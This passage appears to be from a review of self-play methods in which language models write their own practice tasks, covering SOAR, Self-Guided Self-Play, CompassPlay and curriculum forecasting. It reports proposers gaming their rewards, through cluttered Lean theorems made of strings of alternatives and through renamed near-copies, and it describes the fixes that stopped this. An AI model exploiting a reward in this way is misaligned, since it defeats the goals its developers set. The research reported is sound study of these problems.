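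The proposer's programs often contained comments explaining what each part did. When Zhao and colleagues removed these comments to make the puzzles harder, performance fell sharply. They think the comments had served as hints from the proposer to the solver, making some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable.

### Harder puzzles, more uniform answers

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, looked more closely at what changes during this training. They ran Absolute Zero's code on the 3B and 7B coder models. From the 7B run they took 800 output puzzles written at different stages and had both the trained and the untrained model attempt each one eight times. The later puzzles were harder. The trained model also varied the length of its answers with the difficulty more than the untrained one did.

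Chae and colleagues found that entropy dropped during training as the model settled into fewer ways of answering. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy stayed higher in a 3B version that wasn't trained as a proposer, perhaps because that version received fewer updates. But Zhao and colleagues found that the puzzles became more varied. They measured how much each new program differed from earlier ones and how often answers repeated.

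Low entropy matters for pass@k because extra attempts help less when they resemble one another. On coding and mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better than the originals when k was small and worse when k was large, though the difference at large k wasn't statistically significant. These results fit the view that training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but they are weak evidence that training removed any ability. Chae and colleagues think that Absolute Zero may preserve the original model's range better than ordinary training with verifiable rewards.

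They also tested a reward that pays most for puzzles with a solve rate of 50%:

proposer's reward = 1 − 2 × |solve rate − 0.5|

A solve rate of 0 or 1 still earns nothing. The puzzle with two correct attempts out of eight now earns 0.5 instead of 0.75, and one with four earns 1. Final accuracy fell by 2% with this reward, even though a 50% solve rate should be ideal by the arithmetic of mixed groups. The drop is too small to show that harder puzzles are better. The case for 50% is also weaker here because Absolute Zero's algorithm averages over many puzzles instead of over attempts at a single one.

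Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer is the critical component because it supplies increasingly difficult puzzles. Their experiments show that the puzzles get harder, but not that the added difficulty caused the improvement. The results without proposer training suggest that much of the gain comes from practising on almost any reasonable supply of valid puzzles.

### Can the model go beyond where it started?

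Chae and colleagues also argue that Absolute Zero can't take a model beyond the reasoning capacity it started with. They adapt a proof from earlier work on reinforcement learning. In simplified form, each update changes the probability of an answer like this:

new probability = old probability × weight / total

Answers that earned more get a larger weight, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero after every update, because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. So if the original model has no chance of producing a correct answer to a problem, neither does the trained model. The same argument applies to the proposer, so it can never write a puzzle that the original model had no chance of writing.

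The proof holds under its assumptions, but those are quite far from real training. Language models normally give every possible sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so the strict version rules out almost nothing. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for answers that start out extremely unlikely. This version limits how much the combined probability of those answers can grow in one update, and Chae and colleagues infer that it stays negligible. But small increases compound, so if the limit allowed growth of 2% per update, 500 updates could multiply a probability by about 20,000, from one in a million to one in fifty. The limit alone doesn't rule this out, although it would be hard to reinforce an answer the model almost never produces.

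The formula also treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on an easy puzzle can therefore make the right answer to a harder one more likely before the model has ever found that answer, as in Matiisen and colleagues' mazes.

Chae and colleagues list several ways around the limit: exploration outside the model's own likely answers, training data from another source, new tools, or a different starting model. None of these depends on who writes the problems. Their argument also applies to a model trained this way on human-written problems, so it concerns the training method, not self-chosen practice in particular. The measurements cover only two small models.

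### What people had fixed

"Zero data" refers only to the practice problems. The models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, which affects the problems they propose. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write questions without any starting examples, and the range of questions differed markedly from model to model.

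People also wrote detailed instructions for the proposer. The prompts for output and input puzzles call for programs that need "deep algorithmic reasoning" and keep track of information through several steps. They suggest structures such as trees and graphs, name techniques such as dynamic programming and backtracking, and set a ten-second time limit. The prompts describe a good exercise, though they don't lay out a syllabus. Some of what seems to be the model's judgement about useful practice was therefore already in the prompt.

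The Python checks matter at least as much. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that removing the filter on proposed tasks made a similar system collapse irreversibly, whatever reward the system used. In Absolute Zero, people made four of the five decisions: the goal of better reasoning, the grading, the training method and the stopping point. The model chose the tasks and could write any program that passed the checks, but only within three formats that people had chosen.

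### The same idea with tools

Running Python code can produce the answer to a coding puzzle, but checking whether an agent has handled a customer's request properly requires a separate test. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the model write that test as well. Their agent, Llama-3.1-8B, first explores a set of tools, such as tools for looking up and changing orders in a simulated shop. It then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks whether the instruction has been carried out, an example solution, and three failed attempts. An automatic filter keeps the task only if the checking program accepts the solution and rejects all three failed attempts.

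In the shop, only 5.2% of the model's proposals passed. When the filter tested only the example solution, it let through many checking programs that were too lenient, including some that accepted an agent that had done nothing. Adding the failed attempts to the test eliminated wrongly accepted work in a sample that one researcher checked by hand. Many tasks were still impossible, usually because the instruction left something out, such as which order to return.

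The agent practised on 800 of its own tasks and learned from its successful attempts. Its average success rate across four test environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model wrote tasks without exploring first and judged its own success, reached only 12.9%. The two methods differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that a model can write useful grading rules if something outside the model tests them.

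This agent had more control over grading than Absolute Zero's model, but it learned nothing about choosing tasks, because the model that wrote them stayed fixed and earned no reward for good ones. In an environment built around calculations, the agent learned less from 800 of its own tasks than from 800 based on human-written examples. The skills it gained were mostly specific to each environment, such as asking for an email address and postcode before looking up a customer service account. One model trained on the tasks from all four environments averaged 23.0%, slightly below the 23.5% average from training a separate model for each.

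## Rewarding a proposer for the progress it causes

The learnability reward encourages a proposer to write problems of suitable difficulty, whether or not the solver learns anything useful from them. The early robots practised where they were measurably improving, which is closer to the real aim. That rule is harder to apply when a proposer writes its own problems, because each problem is new and has no record of past attempts. The only direct way to find out what the solver learns from a problem is to train on it. SOAR, a system from 2026, does this and rewards the proposer for the solver's improvement. Self-Guided Self-Play keeps a difficulty reward but adds a language model's judgement of which problems will be useful. Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data estimates progress from how a task would change the solver's weights.

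### SOAR: paying for a measured gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, collected problems that a small model seemed unable to solve, then tested whether the same model could write exercises that would help it solve them. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. It attempted thousands of competition problems 128 times each, and the researchers kept those it failed every time. This left 719 problems from the MATH collection and 1,428 from HARP. The researchers used half of each set for training and half for testing.

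SOAR starts with two copies of the model, a proposer (the "teacher") and a solver (the "student"). It has an outer loop that trains the proposer and an inner loop that trains the solver:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, and the system splits them into four sets of 64.
2. In the inner loop, the solver trains on one set for ten steps and then attempts 64 of the hard training problems. The system does this four times per set to even out luck, and returns the solver to its starting weights each time.
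3. Every question in a set earns the set's average gain.
4. The outer loop then adjusts the proposer to make questions like those in the better sets more likely.

The gain is a simple difference:

reward = accuracy on the hard problems after practice − accuracy before practice

Suppose the solver answers one of the 64 hard problems correctly before practice and an average of two afterwards. The gain is 1/64, so each of the 64 questions in that set receives a reward of about 0.016, even if the solver learned nothing from it.

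The proposer never sees the hard problems. Its prompt suggests some areas of mathematics and a format, and it learns everything else about the problems through the reward. Sundaram and colleagues left sample questions out of the prompt partly because the proposer often copied them in early trials.

If the solver always went back to its original weights, the proposer would only learn to write questions that help a solver at that level. So when the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, SOAR promotes a solver trained on the best set to be the new starting point, and later questions have to improve on that solver. SOAR also saves the questions that led to each promotion. No run had more than four promotions, and the saved collections that the researchers tested held only 128 to 256 questions.

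Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions by training fresh copies of the model on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives the results on the hard test problems, in percent.

| Practice material | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | HARP pass@1 | HARP pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
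| Plus 128 questions from a proposer trained for learnability | 1.0 | 14.1 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Plus 128 questions from a SOAR proposer | 1.6 | 19.1 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Plus the questions SOAR saved | 1.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 12.3 |
| Plus 128 human-written MATH problems | 2.1 | 21.8 | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| Plus all 6,750 MATH training problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 16.2 |

Adding the saved questions to the hard problems raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and about 4 on HARP, compared with training on the hard problems alone. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not trained on. But 128 human-written problems drawn at random from MATH did better on the MATH test and about as well on HARP. SOAR's questions are therefore most useful when no suitable exercises are available.

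Sundaram and colleagues explain that the original model could score 7.5% on problems it had failed 128 times each because a run of failures still leaves room for a small chance of success. If the model solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing that problem 128 times in a row, and a pass@32 of about 8%. The experiment therefore shows that practice made very rare successes more common, not that the model learned to solve problems it had no chance of solving.

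SOAR uses a lot of compute. Each round takes 16 training runs of the solver, and a full run of SOAR occupied 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, 16 to 20 times the compute needed to train one fresh solver. The researchers tested whether ordinary training could use extra compute equally well by giving it four times as many attempts per hard problem. Its pass@32 on MATH reached 12.4%, compared with 18.9% for SOAR. This test still used much less compute than SOAR, but ordinary training also got worse when it went on for longer, so more compute might not have closed the gap.

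### Measured gains against learnability

The learnability proposers in the table went through the same procedure as SOAR's proposers, except for the reward. They did worse on average and were less reliable. Solvers that practised on questions from one of the three learnability proposers made little or no progress, while questions from the other two were sometimes very effective.

The learnability proposers' questions had also become much more alike. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The score was about 35 for questions from the untrained model and between 32 and 35 for SOAR's proposers, but only 11 for the learnability proposers.

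This is decent evidence that measured progress is the safer reward, though the comparison somewhat disadvantaged learnability. With three proposers, one failure lowers the average a lot. Each question received the average score of its set, as in SOAR, although a learnability reward can easily score each question separately. Also, nothing checked the proposers' answers, whereas in Absolute Zero a Python interpreter supplies the answers.

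SOAR mostly made the proposer more reliable at writing useful questions, which it could sometimes do before training. Solvers that practised on the untrained proposer's questions beat those that had only the hard problems, but the results varied a lot from run to run. On MATH and HARP, the trained proposer's questions more consistently gave results close to the best of these runs. On OlympiadBench, the difference between the two proposers was less clear. Training did not make the proposer any better at solving the hard problems itself.

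### Good questions with wrong answers

Since nothing checked the proposer's answers, many were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge samples of the questions.

| Questions from | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Learnability proposers | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR proposers | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's saved questions | 64.6% | 32.8% |

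The learnability proposers had the most correct answers, yet their questions taught less than SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that is stuck, a clear, coherent question matters more than a correct answer. That may well be right, but the learnability questions were also far less varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Wrong listed answers probably do limited harm because of how group rewards work. If the listed answer is wrong and none of the solver's attempts match it, every attempt usually earns the same reward, so the question has no effect on training. The question does damage only when the solver sometimes produces the same wrong answer.

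The solver also earned a small reward for putting an answer in the requested format. Format alone can't explain why SOAR's questions beat the untrained model's, because both had to pass the same format check. But it might explain part of the gain that all the proposers produced. Mao and colleagues had obtained large gains from gibberish questions, and SOAR's experiments don't include gibberish questions as a control.

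### Proposer collapse in long runs

The narrowing of the learnability proposers' questions is a mild case of proposer collapse, in which a proposer drifts towards tasks that earn its reward but teach the solver little. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that collapse is why self-play tends to stall in long runs, and they ran self-play long enough to see this happen.

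Their problems were theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof. They started from a large collection of problems that software had translated into Lean, and removed the easy ones and those that appeared to be false. This left 3,323 theorems, and the aim was to prove as many as possible. The proposer and the solver both began as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that specialises in Lean proofs. In each round, the proposer read each theorem that was still unproved and wrote a simpler, related one for practice. The solver then made eight attempts at each theorem, old and new.

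In one version, the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. After about 4 million attempted proofs, the proposer began to produce many more theorems that the solver could learn from, but the theorems had become long and convoluted. More than 80% ended in a string of alternatives, like "a is less than b, or a + b is even, or c is greater than 7", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The new theorems' conclusions were also nearly ten times as long as the originals'.

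The form probably earns a high reward because a proof of any one alternative proves the whole statement. Adding alternatives can make a hard theorem easy enough to prove, while the clutter keeps the solver from succeeding every time. The resulting theorem is suitably difficult but has little to do with the one it was meant to help prove.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide. This is another copy of the starting model, and it scores each practice theorem on three points: relevance to the unproved theorem (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4), and whether it contains redundant assumptions (0 or 1). The combined reward is:

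proposer's reward = difficulty score × Guide score

difficulty score = 1 − solve rate

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The difficulty score works as in Absolute Zero, except that it is also 0 if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The Guide score can't fall below 0, and it is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem with several unrelated alternatives has a complexity of at least 3, so the proposer gets no reward for it. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions has a Guide score of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the system rescales the rewards within the batch.

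With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals throughout the run.

### How much the Guide helped

Bailey and colleagues counted a theorem as solved once Lean had accepted any proof of it. To compare methods beyond the length of the runs, they fitted a curve to the share solved so far:

share solved = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / attempts)^B)

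The ceiling is the share that the method would eventually reach, and B sets how quickly it gets there. Self-Guided Self-Play had a projected ceiling 7% higher than that of the best reinforcement learning method tested, which trained only on the original theorems. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data typically moved the ceiling by 1.1%, so this is a clear difference.

The Guide accounts for a small part of the gain. The projected ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference not far outside the uncertainty of the fit. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. The version without it still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning even though its proposer collapsed, so long, cluttered theorems seem to have been less useful but still of some help.

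Showing the proposer an unproved theorem mattered more. When the proposer wrote theorems on any subject, with only the difficulty reward, the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Training the proposer also helped. A fixed proposer was useful at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote and ran out of suitable practice.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, could prove with four attempts at each. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the smaller model had become the better prover in general, because that model had trained on these theorems for about 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each theorem per round, and a single success at any point counted.

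The solver can collapse too. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with the CISPO algorithm, its attempts at a given theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and couldn't learn, and the projected ceiling was essentially the same as with no practice theorems.

### Who guided the Guide

The name "self-guidance" is only partly accurate, because people worked out the standard that the model applied. Bailey and colleagues first did a long trial run, read the theorems that the proposer was writing, identified their flaws and told the Guide to mark them down. They repeated this until they had a rubric that worked. The rubric specifically penalises strings of unrelated alternatives, the flaw that took over when the Guide was absent. They also used another model's examples to teach the Guide the right format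 for its scores.

A fixed rubric may not cover the next kind of flaw. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need a Guide that learns, perhaps from records of which practice theorems led to a proof of the target theorem. At present the Guide predicts how useful a practice theorem will be, but nothing tests that prediction. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the practice theorems for that target. This could mean that the practice helped, or that the solver was getting better at both the target and the practice theorems.

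Earlier theorem provers had similar trouble. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, point out that one system, STP, needed filters to remove artificially complicated theorems, and that the proposer in another, Minimo, wrote longer theorems instead of deeper ones. They suggest rewarding diversity, an idea that is so far theoretical. In their framework, two theorems are neighbours if any prover would find them about equally hard, and a prover's knowledge is diverse if many further theorems lie within a few steps of those it can prove. Two provers that know the same number of theorems may therefore differ in diversity.

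*Survive or Collapse* argues that the filter on proposed tasks matters more than the reward. In its experiments on predicting the output of programs, the untrained model scored about 14%. With a filter like Absolute Zero's, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% under all three combinations of rewards tested. Without the filter, it fell below 1% under all four combinations tested. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) builds a filter into the reward, so a badly formed task earns nothing even if its difficulty is suitable.

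These filters stop invalid tasks, but a validity check would have let through many of the cluttered theorems in Lean, because the solver could prove them and Lean accepted the proofs. A proposer needs a validity check to avoid training on nonsense, and something more to avoid tasks that are valid but pointless.

### Estimating progress from gradients

SOAR measures what a task teaches by training on it, while the Guide judges the task without training on it. Gradients can also provide evidence of what a task teaches, using less compute than SOAR. A gradient is a list with one number for each of a model's weights, showing how the error on a task would change if that weight changed slightly. If the gradients for two tasks point in similar directions, a small step of training on one should also reduce the error on the other.

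*CompassPlay* uses this idea in Absolute Zero's setting. It compares the gradient for each new coding puzzle with the average gradient for 32 mathematics problems that have known solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The model never trains on the mathematics problems, and the proposer never sees them.

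This reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. Part of the lead came from extra compute, because calculating the gradients made each training step take over a third longer. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the lead was 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

*CompassPlay* also reports a trial of SOAR in this setting. SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds, while CompassPlay averaged 95 GPU-hours for 200 rounds. The model trained with SOAR ended up worse than it started. This was a single short run of a reconstruction that differed from the original in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works.

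Gradient rewards can lead a proposer to copy, because the easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to repeat the theorem. The Lean version of CompassPlay used 3,323 theorems from Bailey and colleagues' experiment. The proposer read a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and its reward depended on how well the gradients for the two theorems matched. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. In one run of each method, the solver had proved 2,031 of the original theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 with a plain difficulty reward.

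### Two models that start from nothing

CompassPlay needs reference problems to define progress. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used neither reference problems nor pretrained models. Its proposer and solver both started from random weights.

The proposer writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and running them produces sequences of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it, which is how language models learn from text. Any string of instructions is a valid program, so the proposer can't make a syntax error. In principle the language can express any computation, but the system limits how long each program runs.

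Cowsik and colleagues first considered paying the proposer for sequences that the solver found hard to predict. This has the same flaw as the robot staring at static, because a program can print random bytes and be as hard to predict as it likes. They chose a reward based on what the solver has recently managed to learn:

reward = |gradient for the program's output · (older weights − current weights)|

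The older weights come from halfway through the training so far, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The full formula also scales each entry the way the training algorithm scales its updates. Suppose the solver has just two weights, and subtracting their current values from the older ones gives (3, 1). An output with gradient (2, 0) earns 6, because training on it would push the weights further in the direction they have already moved. An output with gradient (0, 2) earns 2, and one with gradient (1, −3) earns 0, because the two products, 3 and −3, cancel out.

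An output that the solver already predicts well has a gradient close to zero and receives almost no reward. Random bytes can have a large gradient, but it shouldn't line up with the solver's path because they contain nothing to learn. The reward uses an absolute value, so an output that moves the weights backward along the path receives as much as one that moves them forward. Removing the absolute value made little difference.

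### Learned programs against random ones

Cowsik and colleagues mainly compared self-play with a fixed distribution of programs. This baseline draws instructions at random until it draws the one that ends the program, so it can produce anything the proposer can, but it never adapts to the solver. They tested both approaches on natural data that neither model had trained on, including web text, images, speech and music. As compute increased, the solver's predictions improved steadily with self-play and much more slowly with the fixed distribution.

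By round 512, after about half a million new programs, the proposer had also written some that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million programs from the fixed distribution.

Smaller experiments, with models of about a million parameters, help show where the gain came from. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better and blind guessing scores 8.

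| How the system chose programs | Web text | C code | Images | 8-bit audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random distribution | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.83 | 3.93 |
| Reward for the measured fall in error | 7.40 | 6.37 | 7.59 | 3.67 |
| Gradient rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
| Gradient rewards | 5.34 | 4.16 | 5.96 | 2.27 |

Rewarding the proposer for the measured fall in error after one training step did worse than rewarding it for the gradient estimate. SOAR also rewards measured gains, but it measures them on real problems after ten steps and averages four runs. The change after a single step, on the same output that the solver has just trained on, is a much weaker indicator of lasting progress. Some runs with the single-step reward also failed badly, which raised its average error.

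The shuffled version calculates the usual rewards but assigns them to the wrong programs, so they carry no information about which programs are useful. It kept 74% of the improvement over the fixed distribution on web text, 83% on code, 61% on audio and 37% on images. Most of the gain on web text, code and audio therefore didn't depend on rewarding the right programs. It likely came from the rest of the system, which keeps a varied archive of programs sorted by length and by how deeply their loops are nested, makes small changes to them, and reuses old ones. The comparison with the fixed distribution thus overstates what the gradient reward contributed, though the correct rewards did help on every kind of data in the table.

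### What "zero data" leaves out

Neither model trained on natural data, but Cowsik and colleagues used some to tune the experiment. They chose the learning rates, the batch size and the strength of one penalty by checking which settings gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this lets in a little information about the test. They didn't use images, speech or music for tuning, so the results on those are cleaner.

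People also shaped the space of programs. The basic language has eight instructions, and Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for common operations because these seemed to make self-play more efficient. The program that printed the geometric sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 used a shortcut for tripling a number, so the discovery was easier than it sounds. The comparison with the fixed distribution is still fair because that distribution had the same shortcuts.

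Models later trained on natural data needed fewer tokens when they started from the self-play weights. On a set of sound recordings, the number fell from 496 million tokens (here, bytes) to 320 million. These figures exclude the self-play itself, which had a budget of 34 billion tokens, and much of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is too early to tell whether the method would be worthwhile for a large model.

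### What each reward costs and what it needs from people

| System | What the proposer's reward measures | Main extra cost | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | The solver's gain on real problems after practice | 16 training runs per round | Hard problems with answers |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Difficulty, and a model's opinion of relevance and clarity | One Guide score per practice theorem | Theorems to prove and the Guide's rubric |
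| CompassPlay (coding) | Whether training on a task should help on reference problems | Gradients for each eligible task | 32 problems with solutions |
| Self-play pretraining | Whether a task continues the solver's recent learning | A gradient calculation for each program | The programming language, and natural data for tuning |

SOAR's reward is the hardest of these to exploit, because the proposer can't see the problems that determine it and people supplied the correct answers. It is also the slowest and the least precise, since 64 questions share one score. The faster rewards score each task separately, but they depend on a prediction about which tasks will help. The cluttered theorems and the renamed copies both appeared where a proposer could earn a reward without serving its purpose.

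Basing the reward on real problems also gives the proposer a goal that people have chosen. In SOAR and Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer can write almost any exercise, but it is rewarded only if the exercise helps with, or seems relevant to, problems on a list. The pretraining system comes closest to having no outside goal, because its reward depends only on the solver's own history. But people still chose sequence prediction as the skill to learn.

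The systems differ more in how much control the proposer has over grading. In Self-Guided Self-Play, Lean checks every proof, and in the pretraining system, the program's output is the right answer. SOAR's proposer writes the answers that the solver trains on, so it largely controls the grading of practice, and nearly two-thirds of its answers were wrong. The experiment could tolerate this because the proposer had no control over the final test, which used the human answers to determine whether practice had worked.

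## Can language models foresee what practice will teach?

SOAR had to train a solver to find out what a set of questions taught, and CompassPlay had to compute a gradient for each puzzle. By contrast, a piano teacher who has taught other pupils can predict that a month of scales will make next term's sonata easier, even if it does little for this week's piece. Language models were trained on a great deal of text about how skills build on one another, so they may be able to make similar predictions.

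### What a practice task is worth

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out what such a prediction has to cover. In words, their formula is:

value of practising a task now = gain on that task + immediate gains on other tasks + gains from all later practice

Each gain is the expected change in a task's success rate, multiplied by the task's importance. The last term assumes that the learner chooses its later practice as well as possible.

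Learning progress estimates only the first term. Three conditions together guarantee that the task with the largest immediate gain is the best choice:

1. All tasks are equally important.
2. Practising one task has no immediate effect on the others.
3. Practising a task doesn't change how much the learner can gain from later practice.

If the first condition fails, multiplying each gain by the task's importance corrects for it. The other two conditions are harder to do without, and they seldom hold for a neural network, which uses the same weights for every task.

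Suppose an agent in a survival game has time for two practice sessions, and all tasks count equally. The table gives made-up gains in percentage points.

| First session | Gain on that task | Gain on other tasks | Best gain from second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find water | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Fight zombies | 6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Make a pickaxe | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |

Making a pickaxe has the smallest immediate gain, but it gives the agent some practice at gathering wood and makes mining stone learnable, which is where the 25 points come from. An agent that chose by immediate gain would look for water and end up 12 points worse off.

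Learning progress also can't rank tasks that the learner has never solved, because they all show zero progress whether the learner is close to solving them or will never solve them.

### A forecast made before training

Pappalardo and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply the missing information. They used Craftax, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and descends through nine floors. They wrote 256 goals for it, from holding one piece of wood to finding the Necromancer on the last floor. The learner was a neural network with about 6 million parameters that started with no knowledge of the game.

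Before training, the researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a description of the game, the goals, the learner and the training procedure. They asked which goals would help with which others, either directly or by making later practice more productive. For each goal, they also asked which one to three other goals the learner should be able to achieve before practicing that goal directly would start to work. They asked each question five times, with the goals in a different order each time, and measured the strength of a link between two goals as the share of the five answers that included it. This took 480 queries, and the language model was not used after that.

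During training, the system combined the links with measured progress:

priority = √(absolute learning progress) × (importance + downstream potential)

A goal has high downstream potential if it is strongly linked to important goals the learner hasn't yet mastered. Indirect links count for less. The system chose 80% of its practice by this priority and 10% at random. The last 10% went to goals the learner still mostly failed, favoring those it seemed ready for because it could manage the goals leading up to them.

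In one experiment, only one goal mattered, and the other 255 served only as practice for it. When the target was to hold 64 pieces of wood, the system spent much of its time on smaller amounts while success at 64 was still zero. It moved on to the target as the smaller amounts became reliable. The table shows how often the learner reached three of the four targets after about 1.5 billion steps in the game, averaged over five runs.

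| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 wood | 0% | 17% |

On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success, but the learner reached that level sooner with the forecasts. A learner that practised only the target had no success on any of the four targets by the end.

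These gains are large, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to learning progress. The simpler method multiplied progress by importance, and only the target had any importance, so it ranked all the stepping stones equally. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore tried giving half the importance to the other 255 goals. The simpler method then learned more quickly to defeat skeletons, but did worse on the dungeon and still never held 64 wood or placed a furnace.

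The choice of targets probably also made the forecasts look better than they are. Pappalardo and colleagues first tried each candidate target in one run per method and dropped two on which every method failed. The results therefore leave out targets that couldn't be reached even with the forecasts. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points for the dungeon.

To test whether the content of the forecasts mattered, the researchers shuffled the names of the goals in the map of links. The shuffled map kept some of the benefit. In the runs that succeeded on the furnace and the dungeon, it had by chance given a high value to a real prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe. A mostly wrong forecast may therefore still be useful if it identifies one or two real prerequisites. Information about which goals were ready to learn helped less. It often led to earlier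 success without raising the final level.

When all 256 goals counted equally, the advantage was smaller. With the forecasts, the learner improved a little faster at first but ended with a success rate of roughly 13%, about the same as with learning progress alone. The two methods also mastered mostly the same goals. The researchers then tried a learner that, while pursuing one goal, could use skills it had already learned. Its success rate was 31.3% with the forecasts and 25.5% without them, and it had at least some success on 41.3% of the goals instead of 31.6%. Knowing which skills support which others seems to help a learner more when it can reuse them directly. With either learner, learning progress did better than both random choice and a rule that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty.

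The forecasts covered only helpful effects, so they could not show whether practising one goal might damage another. People had also supplied many of the intermediate goals. The list included holding 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pieces of wood, which is close to a complete sequence of lessons that the language model only had to identify.

### A model that redesigns its own practice

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model in training do the forecasting. In their puzzles, several pieces sit on a square grid with holes. The model, Qwen3-4B, must write a path for each piece so that all of them reach their goals without colliding or falling into a hole. Sometimes a piece has to wait for another to pass.

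A program generates the puzzles. For each of eight grid sizes, from 3×3 to 10×10, it has three settings: the share of the puzzles that use that size, the share of squares that are holes, and the share of puzzles in which a piece has to wait. The first round of training used random settings. After each round, the model read a count of its failures by type and grid size, along with its earlier settings and results, and chose the settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. All three rounds used puzzles with two pieces, while the test used puzzles with three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions.

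| Version | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Training on one random set of settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Settings chosen by the untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Settings chosen by the model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| The same, with full details of the training algorithm in the prompt | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

With three pieces, training on one random set of settings gained 25.6 points, and letting the model choose its settings added another 11.3. That extra gain doesn't isolate the effect of choice, because the random settings stayed the same throughout. New random settings in each round might also have helped by adding variety, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

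The last row of the table is a reason for caution. The setup there differs from the one in the row above only in how much information the prompt included about the model's training, yet it produced fewer valid solutions than random settings did. Either the method is very sensitive to its prompt or results vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues also chose the final prompt from six versions by comparing scores on the test puzzles, which somewhat inflates the winning score.

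The paper lists as a contribution that the small model designed environments better than much larger models, including GPT and Gemini. But the results tables appear to show how well the larger models *solved* the puzzles without training on them. The best of these, Kimi-K2.5, found valid solutions to 46.2% of the three-piece puzzles, and GPT-5.4 to 32.5%. It is still unclear whether a stronger model would design better practice for Qwen3-4B.

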